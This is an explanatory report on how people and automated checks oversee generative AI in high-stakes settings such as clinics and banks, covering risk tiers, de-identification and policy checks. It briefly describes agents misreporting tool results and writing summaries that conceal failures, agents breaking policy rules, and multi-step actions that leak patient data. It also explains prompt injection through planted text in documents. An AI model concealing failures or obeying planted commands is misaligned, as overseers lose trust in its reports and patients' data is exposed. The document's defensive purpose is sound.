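# Human review and automated checks in high-sensitivity generative AI workflows

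## Who checks what a generative system produces

Generative AI systems produce new text, code, images or sequences of actions in response to a request. Many of the systems that organisations build into their work run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce a plausible but possibly false continuation of whatever they receive. An error by a shopping assistant may do little harm, but one in a hospital, bank or records office can injure a patient, send money to the wrong account, expose private data or permanently delete files. A process in which one wrong output can do this kind of damage is a high-sensitivity workflow, and whoever runs one has to decide whether people, software or both should check the outputs.

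### From request to commit point

Hospitals have used generative AI to draft replies to patients' messages and have described the workflow. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. Each message that a patient sends through the hospital's online portal falls into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. (The paper attributes this sorting to a language model in one sentence and to the patient in another.) Each category has its own prompt, a set of written instructions that goes to the model with the message and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and current medication. The model, GPT-4, writes a draft. The clinician sees the message and the draft, and starts from either the draft or a blank reply.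 The clinician sends the final reply, but the software does not let them send the draft straight away because the hospital made review mandatory.

The commit point is the step after which an output has an effect in the world, such as sending a message, making a payment, deleting data or publishing a page. A bad output can be thrown away before this step, but afterwards somebody has to repair the harm.

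A check can sit at four places along this path. Before the model runs, a check on the request can strip out personal data, or send a message about chest pain to a nurse without asking for a draft. After the model runs, a check on the draft can catch problems such as a recommendation for a drug that the chart lists as an allergy. A third check, just before the action, covers details such as the recipient or the amount. For a letter to a patient, the second and third checks are nearly the same, because the draft is what gets sent. They differ more when the model runs as an agent, meaning software that uses a language model to carry out several steps with tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. The same line of code, for example, can be harmless in a test copy of a database but do severe damage in the live one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni et al.,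 2026) insists on separating a model's output from an agent's decision, and that decision from the action, and calls for control at the moment of action.

A check after release can find errors while there is still time to correct them, as well as faults that no single output reveals, but it cannot stop the release itself. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over days or weeks and then retrains or redesigns the system. Unfair treatment of a group of patients, for example, may appear only under systemic oversight.

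Testing before launch can lower the error rate that a clinic starts with, but it does not check any reply that a real patient will receive. The Dutch team tried each version of its prompts on at least 20 old messages per category, and six physicians then tested the system for three months in a dummy environment.

### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Human-in-the-loop means a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. Human-on-the-loop means the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can stop it. Under fully automated control, software alone determines whether an output or action goes ahead, stops or changes, though people still write the rules and may audit the results. The Dutch hospital kept its clinicians in the loop. If the replies had gone out after ten minutes unless a nurse stopped them, the nurse would have been on the loop. If a filter had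 released them with no nurse watching, control would have been fully automated.

The first of these terms is confusing partly because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three. The idea of a user who must prevent unintended harm while a machine does most of the work comes from aviation. The idea of a person who authorises consequential actions comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In machine learning, the person in the loop supplies labels or feedback from which a model learns, and need not approve anything. One click on an "approve" button can now serve all three purposes. Mitchell and her co-authors worry about this combination because a tired user may approve a poor plan, the developer may treat the approval as a sign of success, and the next model may learn to produce plans that users approve without much scrutiny.

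The debate over autonomous weapons drew the sharpest distinctions between levels of human control. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divided robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that select and attack targets under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). It grouped on-the-loop weapons with out-of-the-loop ones when supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. The US policy directive of the time went further, and Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted that its term "autonomous weapon system" covered all supervised and unsupervised weapons alike. Supervision can be just as limited in office work, where a clerk who approves a queue faster than anyone could read it is only formally in the loop.

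Usage of "human-in-the-loop" still varies, so it is worth asking what a vendor means by it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the term for systems in which the AI drives decisions and people intervene selectively, and uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person keeps the final say. The selective arrangement is common and useful. Software handles routine cases and passes exceptions and high-risk cases to a person, which is called escalation. Cases that are not escalated get no human approval, even if the product is labelled "human-in-the-loop".

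Practitioners seem to expect people to move away from approving every output. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop as the present default, and many anticipated a move to human-on-the-loop. One interviewee from the energy industry wanted people in the loop at first, then gradually removed as confidence in the system grew. A defence project was an exception because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The interviews don't establish whether confidence in these systems will be justified.

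### Why generated work is hard to check

Earlier AI systems in hospitals and banks often produced one number, such as the probability that a patient has a disease or that a borrower will default. Reviewers knew what the number represented and could later compare it with what happened. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) contrasts generated text with a thermometer reading, which people know in advance is a temperature. Someone reading generated text must first work out whether a passage reports a fact, draws an inference or offers an opinion, because each calls for a different test. The reader must then judge the passage and do whatever the judgment requires, such as rewriting a treatment plan. Naito expects better models to reduce the work of judging, partly because people check less when errors are rare, but sees no reason for them to reduce the work of classifying passages or acting on the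 judgment.

Reviewers often have no single right answer to check a draft against. Bootsma-Robroeks and her co-authors print an exchange with a patient who had recently had norovirus and was due to send in a stool sample. The generated draft explained that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms end, and advised sending the sample after that. The clinician wrote four weeks instead, named the test that the sample was for, and offered further cultures if the value came back high. The draft was fluent and on topic and might have done no harm, but judging whether it was good enough required someone who knew what the test was for.

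Fluent output can mislead the people checking it. Naito points to research in which people tended to judge text true when it was easy to process, and language models write smoothly whether or not the content is accurate. In the studies that Mitchell and colleagues collect, users took a polished style or citations as a sign of accuracy. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes from recorded conversations, observes that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is missing.

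A person overseeing an agent may have to review a plan, intermediate reasoning, dozens of tool calls and a closing summary, all arriving faster than anyone can read. Mitchell and her co-authors describe agents that call a real tool with the wrong parameters or misreport what it returned, and the mistake then carries into every later step. The closing summary is a poor substitute for the full record because it is also generated, and agents sometimes produce reports that conceal a failure.

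Review also depends on volume. Naito writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs in a period, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. One American health system covered in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) generated 21,323 draft replies. In the Dutch hospital, when clinicians kept a fair part of the draft, the median time from last viewing a message to sending a reply was 153 seconds. At that pace, 21,323 replies would take roughly 900 hours, including time spent reading the patient's message and finishing the answer as well as checking the draft.

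If V × L grows at a fixed annual rate g and capacity is otherwise constant, multiplying capacity by κ delays overload by ln κ / ln(1 + g) years. With load growing 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it applies best where anyone may submit as much as they like, as with patent applications. Japan's patent office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the month before. A clinic has a limited number of patients, so the constraint should be milder there, but it still applies. Hu and colleagues report that portal messaging rose 157% above its pre-pandemic level during COVID-19 and stayed high.

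### Counting what a check stops

Any check, human or automated, either stops an output or lets it through. Each output is also either harmful or harmless, whether or not anyone knows it at the time. Outputs therefore fall into four groups. Here are the counts for an imaginary check on 1,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful.

| | Check stops it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
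| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful items the check stops, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, 5 of 20, or 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly stops, 49 of 980, or 5%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. This check gets 946 of the 1,000 items right, or 94.6%, but a check that stopped nothing would score 98% and miss every harmful item. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, more than three quarters of the items this check stops are harmless, and someone has to deal with them.

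The four cells come from signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. EBSCO's *Signal detection theory* gives their usual names as hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the framework to people who oversee AI. Its main lesson for comparing checks is that a catch rate means little by itself, because a reviewer who stops nearly everything will also catch nearly every problem. A better reviewer or filter has a higher catch rate at the same false-alarm rate.

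### A clinic with 10,000 replies

Suppose a clinic sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies to patients each month, and 1% of the drafts, or 100, contain a serious error, such as a wrong dose or reassurance about a symptom that needs urgent care. The commit point is the moment a reply goes to the patient.

The 1% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Measured rates depend heavily on the model, the patients and the definition of harm. In one 2024 study included in Hu and colleagues' review, GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and physicians judged that about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. The study shows that serious errors can be common, but its 7% can't be taken as a current rate because it was a simulation in a dangerous specialty with a model that is now several generations old.

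One side of the debate over human review holds that a person has to answer for each consequential output. If a reply hurts a patient, the clinician who approved it can explain the decision and face the consequences, and a filter can do neither. The same difficulty arises with weapons, according to Human Rights Watch, which said it would be hard, and arguably unfair, to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable for a target the machine selected, and that nobody can punish the machine. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a narrative review, also recommends that a clinician review and edit every draft, because the studies it examined had tested drafting only outside clinical workflows. Hu and colleagues weaken that argument by listing at least six studies inside live record systems. But a broader survey, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging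 through patient portals*, found that clinicians in such pilots needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Some of those edits presumably concerned tone, but few clinicians seem content to send drafts unedited.

The other side focuses on patient outcomes. People get tired and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An automated check applies the same test throughout a night shift, and its owner can measure its miss rate on thousands of known cases. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), which promotes its own tool for testing agents, accepts human review for sensitive decisions but calls it expensive, slow and inconsistent when applied to every transcript and tool call.

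Naito objects that a probabilistic checker itself needs checking, and that approval based on an unverified checker certifies work nobody has reviewed. This seems right about unverified software, but it applies equally to a human reader whose catch rate nobody has measured. Accountability also doesn't strictly require someone to read each item, since a clinic can make a named physician answerable for an automated process, though patients or courts may not accept that. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many of the 100 serious errors a clinician stops, how many the software stops, and whether they miss the same ones.

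## Sorting work by risk before the model runs

The clinic needs a way to decide which drafts go to a clinician, a filter or both before either can stop any of its 100 serious errors. At the Dutch clinicians' pace, handling all 10,000 replies would take about 425 hours a month. Risk classification helps the clinic spend that time selectively by assigning a use, a request or an action to a risk level that determines which checks follow.

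### Use cases, requests and actions

An organisation classifies a use case once, before launch, when it decides whether a model may draft replies to patients and which data and tools it gets. Software then classifies each request as it arrives and each action just before the commit point. Each level needs its own classification because the risk can differ between them. For example, "Please update my address" is a harmless request, but the resulting action redirects every later letter, including letters about test results.

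The Dutch hospital's message categories were based on topic, but risk varies widely within a topic. A question about medications may be about the pharmacy's phone number or about whether to double a dose.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates factors that make an error more damaging from factors that make one more likely. Damage depends on how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and how easily someone can undo its changes. Likelihood rises with the task's complexity, the agent's freedom to plan its own steps, and its exposure to material that outsiders control.

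Some of these dimensions are harder to apply than they look. Reversibility depends on timing as well as the type of action, because a clinic can correct a wrong reply only until the patient acts on it. Severity depends on who is affected. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes software that rewrites medication instructions in plain language, including for people with cognitive disabilities. The software sends a text to a human reviewer if it is too hard for the intended reader, so the same wording can pass for one patient and need review for another. The software exists, but the paper reports no user study.

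Authority is either present or missing, unlike the other dimensions, which are matters of degree. As a rule of thumb, IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent permissions they don't hold themselves. A receptionist who can't change a prescription shouldn't be able to have an agent change it. Missing authority is a reason to refuse an action, however minor it looks otherwise.

Adding up points is a poor way to combine the remaining dimensions into one decision. Suppose a clinic scores severity, irreversibility, personal data and contact with patients from 0 to 3 each. Permanently deleting the only copy of a drug-stock ledger might score 3, 3, 0 and 0, for a total of 6 out of 12, which looks like medium risk. If the highest single score decides instead, the deletion goes straight to a person. IMDA's list of checkpoints works this way because high stakes, irreversibility or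 unusual behaviour alone is enough to call for human approval. The drawback is a longer queue for reviewers.

### A three-tier rule for software engineering

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) gives a complete rule of this kind for AI agents that write code in banks and other regulated businesses. The rule assigns each task to one of three tiers based on four dimensions. Regulatory impact is strategic if a regulator requires human oversight of the function the code affects, such as credit approval, and non-strategic otherwise. Customer proximity is direct, indirect or internal. Reversibility is full, partial or absent, and the data are personal, business or public.

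| Tier | Trigger | What the person does | Evidence specific to the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strategic function | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then authorises deployment | Reviewer's identity, review times, reasons, edits and signed authorisation |
| 2 | Direct effect on customers, or an indirect effect combined with personal data or irreversibility | Approves deployment after the agent has written and tested the code | Reviewer's identity and signed approval |
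| 3 | Everything else | Nothing in advance, but handles exceptions that monitoring raises | Automatic deployment record and monitoring baseline |

The workflow also logs the classification, a trace of how the agent produced the code, and the results of tests and security scans at every tier. In Kang's examples, a change to a loan-approval threshold is Tier 1, a new transfer screen in a banking app is Tier 2, and an extra field in an internal log is Tier 3. Tier 2 is human-in-the-loop at the commit point because a person must approve each deployment, although Kang calls it "human-over-the-loop".

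Two further tests are meant to catch tasks that look safer than they are. A task goes to Tier 1 if the software classifies it with low confidence or if the code connects directly to a strategic function. If the connection is more distant, the task goes to Tier 2.

Kang claims that raising any risk dimension never reduces oversight, but this is not true of the published algorithm, because it runs the connection and confidence tests after the Tier 2 rules. The connection test puts an internal tool in Tier 1 if it connects directly to the credit-approval code. If that tool becomes customer-facing and nothing else changes, the algorithm returns Tier 2 before reaching the connection test, so the riskier tool gets less oversight. Customer-facing code with an uncertain classification skips the confidence test for the same reason. Moving both tests above the Tier 2 rules would fix this.

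The algorithm has another gap, which matters more to a hospital than to a bank's app team. A script that deletes old patient files from an internal database involves personal data and can't be undone, but it has no customer contact. Unless one of the two tests catches it, the algorithm puts it in Tier 3, although Kang describes that tier as only for tasks with low impact on every dimension. A hospital could add a rule that irreversible work on personal data always needs approval.

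An anomaly, a security incident or a new regulation immediately moves a task to a higher tier. Moving it to a lower tier requires at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance department. Twenty is a small number, since a process that fails one time in ten would still produce 20 clean runs in a row about 12% of the time.

Kang's scheme is a proposal, and the estimate that it would keep 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised coding agents is based on assumed inputs. The central case assumes that 70% of tasks fall in Tier 3 and keep 98% of their speed, 20% fall in Tier 2 and keep 85%, and 10% fall in Tier 1 and keep 55%, which averages to 91%. Kang has no deployment data and has not measured how often the rule picks the wrong tier. The second phase of the recommended rollout would provide some of this evidence by running the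 classifier without letting it route tasks and comparing its choices with human judgment.

### Limiting the load without judging content

Kang's rule depends on correct information about what a task touches. Naito tries to avoid such judgments. His proposal, Flow-by-Flow, protects reviewers from overload by counting features of a submission, without judging whether it is right, important or dangerous.

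For a patent application, the features might be the number of claims, pages and cited references. The institution divides each count by the median for that feature over a fixed past period, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results, which it can also weight. An application with twice the median on all three scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but a fifth of the median pages and references scores 10. Without the floor at 1, it would score 0.4, because the low page and reference counts would offset the excess claims. Rating work by its worst dimension also prevents this kind of offsetting.

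The institution also caps the time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over. Ordinary submissions join the queue directly. Anyone who exceeds the score threshold or a personal allowance must spend their own verified time on each extra submission. In Naito's example, the submitter waits at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a ratio of 8 means 16 hours. The office checks the submitter's identity at the start and end. Naito includes the wait only to show that such a path is possible, and doesn't recommend it in this form.

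The proposal gives up checking correctness before review. A short application built on a false claim scores 1 and goes straight into the queue. The cap keeps reviewers from being rushed, but if demand keeps exceeding it, the backlog grows without limit. Waiting is hardest on people with disabilities or long journeys, while a rich company can hire people to wait. In Naito's simulations, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but it did better in fewer than half the runs when submitters learned to evade the score within about six years. The simulations used assumed ranges because nobody has tried the design.

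The score would be useless in a clinic, because a reply recommending ten tablets is as short as a reply recommending one. But the cap on review time seems worth adopting. Patients would wait longer when messages surge, but the clinic would notice that delay more easily than it would notice clinicians reading faster and missing more.

### What happens to a message before the model sees it

Sorting requests by risk determines which checks each one must pass, including some before the model writes anything. In a clinic, the software would first look for restricted topics. A word list can catch "chest pain", but it also flags "no chest pain since the operation" and misses "it feels like someone is sitting on my chest". A trained classifier or a language model can handle more of these variations, but its errors are harder to predict. A match can block the request, send it to a nurse or restrict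 what the model may write about.

Next, the software removes personal identifiers, which matters most if the model runs on another company's computers. Fixed patterns find phone and record numbers. A named-entity recogniser, a model trained to label names, places and dates, finds less regular items, and a language model can use the surrounding text to find more. The software swaps each item for a placeholder such as PATIENT-1, keeps a local list of what each placeholder stands for, and restores the original items in the finished draft.

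Finally, the software screens any documents the system retrieves, such as a referral letter. A language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a letter can work as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. A screen extracts the text, including anything hidden in white type, flags passages that look like orders to a model, and marks the rest as material to read. IMDA rates an agent that reads the open web as more exposed than one limited to a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain, and recommends mapping every route that untrusted data can take through the system. In a clinic, those routes start with patients' messages and attachments. A screen will sometimes miss a planted command, so it also helps to limit what the model can do, for example by letting it only write drafts so that it can't email a medical record to a stranger.

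### How many identifiers get through

Researchers have measured identifier removal more thoroughly than the other input checks, usually by comparing the software's output with text that people have marked up. They report recall, the share of identifiers that the software removes, and precision, the share of removed items that were identifiers. Low precision means the software also deletes diagnoses, drug names and other details a reply may need.

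Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, had clinicians mark the identifying words in 3,650 records from a group of British hospitals. Measured against each other, the clinicians reached 98.6% recall, and every disagreement arose because one of them had overlooked a word. Microsoft's de-identification service reached 95.0%, and an early-2024 version of GPT-4 reached 92.4% after seeing ten examples. The records held 17,496 identifying words, so a 5% miss rate leaves about 875 of them in the text. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.949 on templated tissue reports but 0.672 on free-text reports of bone and joint X-rays. A small open model, Llama-3-8B, reached 99.0% recall, but its precision was 7.7% because it deleted far too much, including diagnoses and symptoms.

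Newer models do better, but they still miss some local terms. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested how well eight language models found identifiers in 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. The best overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. Of the 211 identifiers it missed in one run, 61 were local terms such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building. Naming these kinds of terms in the prompt cut those 61 misses to 13.

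The same experiment casts doubt on the human annotations that the field uses to score tools. In the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, an expert checked 49 apparent false positives and found that all were real identifiers the annotators had missed. Marking the same terms throughout those notes raised the total from 1,531 to 1,758, so the annotators had missed at least 13% of the identifiers there. These notes were selected as the worst cases, but they suggest that published figures understate some tools' precision and that trained people are a less reliable benchmark than the performance of Kuo's clinicians implies.

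A clinic can tune de-identification to miss fewer identifiers or to remove less harmless text. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran such a system entirely on local hardware. Tuned for recall, it found 98.9% of the 889 identifiers in a set of nursing notes and missed about 10, but only about 54% of what it removed was identifying. Tuned for precision, it found 96.5% and missed about 31, and 83.2% of what it removed was identifying. Someone who releases records for research can reasonably favour recall. A clinic that drafts replies has more to lose from over-removal, since a missing drug name can produce a dangerous answer. Running the drafting model locally, or under a contract that forbids the supplier to keep the text, makes a missed identifier less serious and lets the clinic remove less.

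Results on tidy text may not carry over to the way patients write. *RAT-Bench* (2026) found that the recall of name-recognition tools fell sharply when names or addresses appeared in less explicit forms, such as being spelled out, while the recall of tools based on language models often did not.

*Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data* (2025) combined a language model, name recognition and fixed patterns to anonymise summaries of court decisions. The researchers read 542 summaries in full, a 5% sample, and searched the whole set for defendants' names and identity numbers. They found one remaining identity number. This is a good result for defendants, but the search did not cover the names of witnesses or relatives, so their protection in the other 95% depended on more general patterns.

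Removing every name from a text doesn't make it anonymous. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text*, give the example of the only woman who manages IT in her department. Palacios and colleagues describe hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained no names or addresses, yet news reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

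### Four messages to the clinic

Suppose the clinic replaces its topic categories with rules applied in a fixed order. A message about a possible emergency goes to a nurse without a drafted reply. If the software is unsure, or the sender may lack authority, a staff member decides. If the reply would discuss a symptom, dose or result, or the action would disclose or change a record, a person must approve it. Only the remaining replies and actions can go ahead after automated checks alone.

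| Message | Topic chosen by the patient | What decides the level | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you open on Easter Monday?" | General | No chart data, and a wrong answer costs a trip | Automated checks, then release |
| "I missed my blood thinner last night. Should I take two today?" | Medications | Severe harm if wrong, and the patient may act at once | Clinician approves the reply |
| "Please send my daughter's results to her school." | Paperwork | Personal data, doubtful authority, and no way to recall them | Staff confirm consent and recipient before anything leaves |
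| "Can you sign my parking form? My chest has been tight since this morning." | Paperwork | Possible emergency | No draft, and a nurse calls now |

The last two are on the same topic as thousands of routine requests for forms. The Dutch hospital would have sent all four to a clinician, while the clinic saves reviewer time only on the first.

### How sorting fails

If the software relied on the patient's choice of topic, it would answer the message about the parking form with a draft about parking. A later check of the draft alone would find nothing wrong, because the error is the missing advice about the chest. Sorting errors are worse than most because a case assigned too low a risk level skips the checks that might have caught the mistake.

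The sorter therefore limits how many seriously wrong drafts reviewers can stop. Suppose it sends 80 of the clinic's 100 seriously wrong drafts to clinicians and releases the other 20. If clinicians catch 75% of the wrong drafts they see, they stop 60. Perfect clinicians would stop 80, and stopping more would require a better sorter or a check on the supposedly safe cases. Kang concedes that his scheme can't protect against confidently held but wrong information.

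Checks on single actions also miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might look up patients with a certain condition, save the list to a file, and attach the file to a routine email to a supplier. If the software judges the email only by its recipient and wording, each step can look ordinary while the sequence leaks medical data. A limit on single payments has the same weakness if an agent can make ten payments just below it. IMDA describes a related case in which one agent makes up an inventory figure and others reorder goods based on it. To catch these cases, the software has to keep running totals and track where data came from, so that a file made from patient records is still treated as sensitive wherever it goes.

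Categories also go out of date. IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised it in May, adding practices and case studies on topics such as multi-agent systems and automation bias, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports. Kang proposes reviewing the list of regulated functions quarterly, so a new function could be treated as unregulated for up to three months. For example, a clinic's staff could start using the reply tool to write letters to insurers in a single afternoon, well before the next review. Kang's algorithm by default assigns any work that no rule covers to the tier with the least oversight. A clinic would be safer listing the few uses it has judged to be low risk and sending everything else to a person.

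## Checking outputs against written policy

Software can compare a draft with the clinic's rules. One rule might be "never change a dose without a clinician's order". A new nurse would understand this at once, but a programmer would also need details such as where to find the current dose, what counts as an order and who may sign one. The rule also doesn't specify whether it covers replies that change a dose without naming a number, such as "skip tonight's tablet".

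A more testable version would be "If a reply tells a patient to take a drug in an amount or at a time that differs from the latest signed order in the chart, stop the reply." The clinic still has to settle unclear cases. For the patient who missed a dose of a blood thinner, "take two today" clearly breaks the rule, and "take your usual tablet" probably doesn't. The chart has no order for ibuprofen, so suggesting it for a sore knee changes no existing dose, but it could be dangerous for the same patient.

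*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents. It found that 61% gave the agent no safety or security rules, and another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing "anything unsafe". In another benchmark, for customer-records agents, the agent was supposed to refuse one question about a sales lead on privacy grounds but answer an almost identical one. No check could get both right by applying a single rule.

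After the clinic has made its rule precise, it can choose among four kinds of check.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it guarantees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and schemas | Named fields, such as drug, amount and patient number | Pass or fail, and which rule failed | No output that breaks a coded rule gets past the check | Anything outside the fields, including the meaning of free text |
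| Formal logic check | The policy as logical formulas, plus facts taken from the draft and chart | Whether the facts fit the formulas, and why | The conclusion follows from the formulas and facts | Formulas that misstate the policy, and facts that misstate the text |
| Trained classifier | The draft, sometimes with chart data | A label or a score | Nothing about a single draft | Harm unlike its training examples |
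| Model judge | The policy, the draft and any records supplied | A verdict, usually with a written reason | Nothing about a single draft | Errors that depend on facts it lacks or has wrong |

### Fixed rules and schemas

A schema is a fixed list of fields and the values each may take. A clinic could use one to require the model to return every dose instruction as a separate record, with the drug, amount and time in their own fields. Ordinary code then compares each record with the patient's chart. If the draft gives 10 mg and the chart shows an order for 5 mg, the code always stops the reply.

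The weakness of checking fields is that the prose may not match them. A model might put one tablet in the field and write "two tablets" in the reply. A response template prevents this because the software builds the sentence from the checked fields, though the reply sounds stiffer.

Hong and colleagues judged that this kind of code could enforce 93 of 126 policy requirements (74%) across a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent. Nearly all of those 93 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The share was lowest for the medical-records agent, at 34 of 57 (60%). Language models wrote that agent's policy, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much of a real hospital's rules code could enforce.

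The other requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One common-sense requirement barred an agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A programmer could enforce this by blocking compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that would turn away people who ask for their money back in other words.

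Enforcing a rule in code is much safer than only stating it in the model's prompt. With prompts alone, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Code eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed. Using a stronger model also helps, but it isn't enough because violations remain common. On one benchmark, they occurred in 52% of runs with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5.

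A perfect score on coded rules does not show whether an agent followed the rest of the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) replayed the medical-records agent's runs against a broader set of rules. With the guardrails from Hong and colleagues in place, the agent broke none of the 23 rules the guardrails covered, but it broke other parts of the policy in 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 adversarial ones. A clinic whose dashboard shows no violations should next find out what fraction of the policy is in the code.

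### Formal logic checks

The first step in a formal logic check is to turn the dose rule into a formula. A first attempt might be "For every drug, if the reply contains an instruction for the patient to take amount x and the chart contains an order for amount y, then x equals y."

A solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of formulas, can test this before any patient writes in. If the clinic searches for a reply that recommends a drug without an order and still passes, the solver returns the ibuprofen case. That reply passes because the chart has no order for ibuprofen, so the formula has nothing to compare. The clinic can repair the rule by requiring a signed order for exactly amount x. Ordinary testing might have found this gap, but only if somebody thought of the case, whereas a solver can cover every case the formulas can express.

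The software must turn a real draft's prose into facts before it can check the draft. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) convert a company's written guidance into logical rules and a set of small questions. A language model answers each question from the document, and a symbolic program applies the rules to the answers. They tested this method on confidentiality agreements, but the clinic's questions could be "Which drugs does the reply mention?" and "How much of each does it tell the patient to take?" A wrong verdict from this method is easier to trace than one from a model that reads everything and answers yes or no.

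The translation can still fail. If the model reads "half your usual 10 mg" as 10 mg, the solver will correctly prove that 10 equals 10, and the wrong dose will go out. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses proofs to decide whether an agent may call a tool, therefore limits its guarantees to the formal specification and trusted inputs.

Vendors advertise very high accuracy for such checks. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives a figure of "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. This is a vendor's claim, and "up to" suggests a best result. The figure also doesn't show how many wrong replies the checks catch. A check that recognised 99% of correct replies would wrongly flag 1% of them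 and could still miss any share of the wrong ones. According to AWS's product documentation, the checks return findings without blocking anything, so the customer has to write the code that stops a reply.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled, then scores each new text. The owner sets a threshold, and the software stops any draft that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful drafts but also stops more harmless ones.

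These classifiers can do well when the wording makes the danger clear. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested small open classifiers on medical queries. Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones, with false-alarm rates of 6.4% and 1.3%. The study scored each classifier together with the language model behind it, so the model's own refusals may explain some of the success. Blocked users got a rejection with no clinical guidance, which is a poor response to someone who may need help.

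A wrong dose is harder to spot because its wording can be ordinary. For *MedGuardBench*, Khosravi, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 5,001 scenarios that each pair a prescription with a 20-field patient profile, including allergies, kidney function and current drugs. In this test, ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but unsafe for a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner. The table shows results for 11 drugs that the trained model had not seen.

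| Model | Training for this task | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-7B | None | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-Guard-2-8B | None | 97.4% | 80.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | None | 89.1% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, a general model | None | 83.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Patient profiles and a written check of each risk | 96.0% | 7.2% |

ShieldGemma-2B falsely flagged only 1.3% of harmless medical queries but more than half of the safe prescriptions. Adding or removing the patient's profile barely changed the untrained models' verdicts. They differed mainly in how readily they flagged prescriptions, and none seems to have used the patient's details effectively.

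Training on profiles helped a lot. Khosravi and colleagues report a miss rate of about 2–4% and a false-alarm rate of 7–12% for their best models. Most models raised fewer false alarms after they learned to write out evidence for each of 17 risk categories before giving a verdict. Supplying the check ready-made in the prompt didn't have the same effect. A different kind of training, which rewarded models for naming the right risks, made them better at multi-step problems, such as recognizing that a penicillin allergy makes a related antibiotic risky. But it raised ShieldGemma-2B's false-alarm rate from 15.4% to 40.1%.

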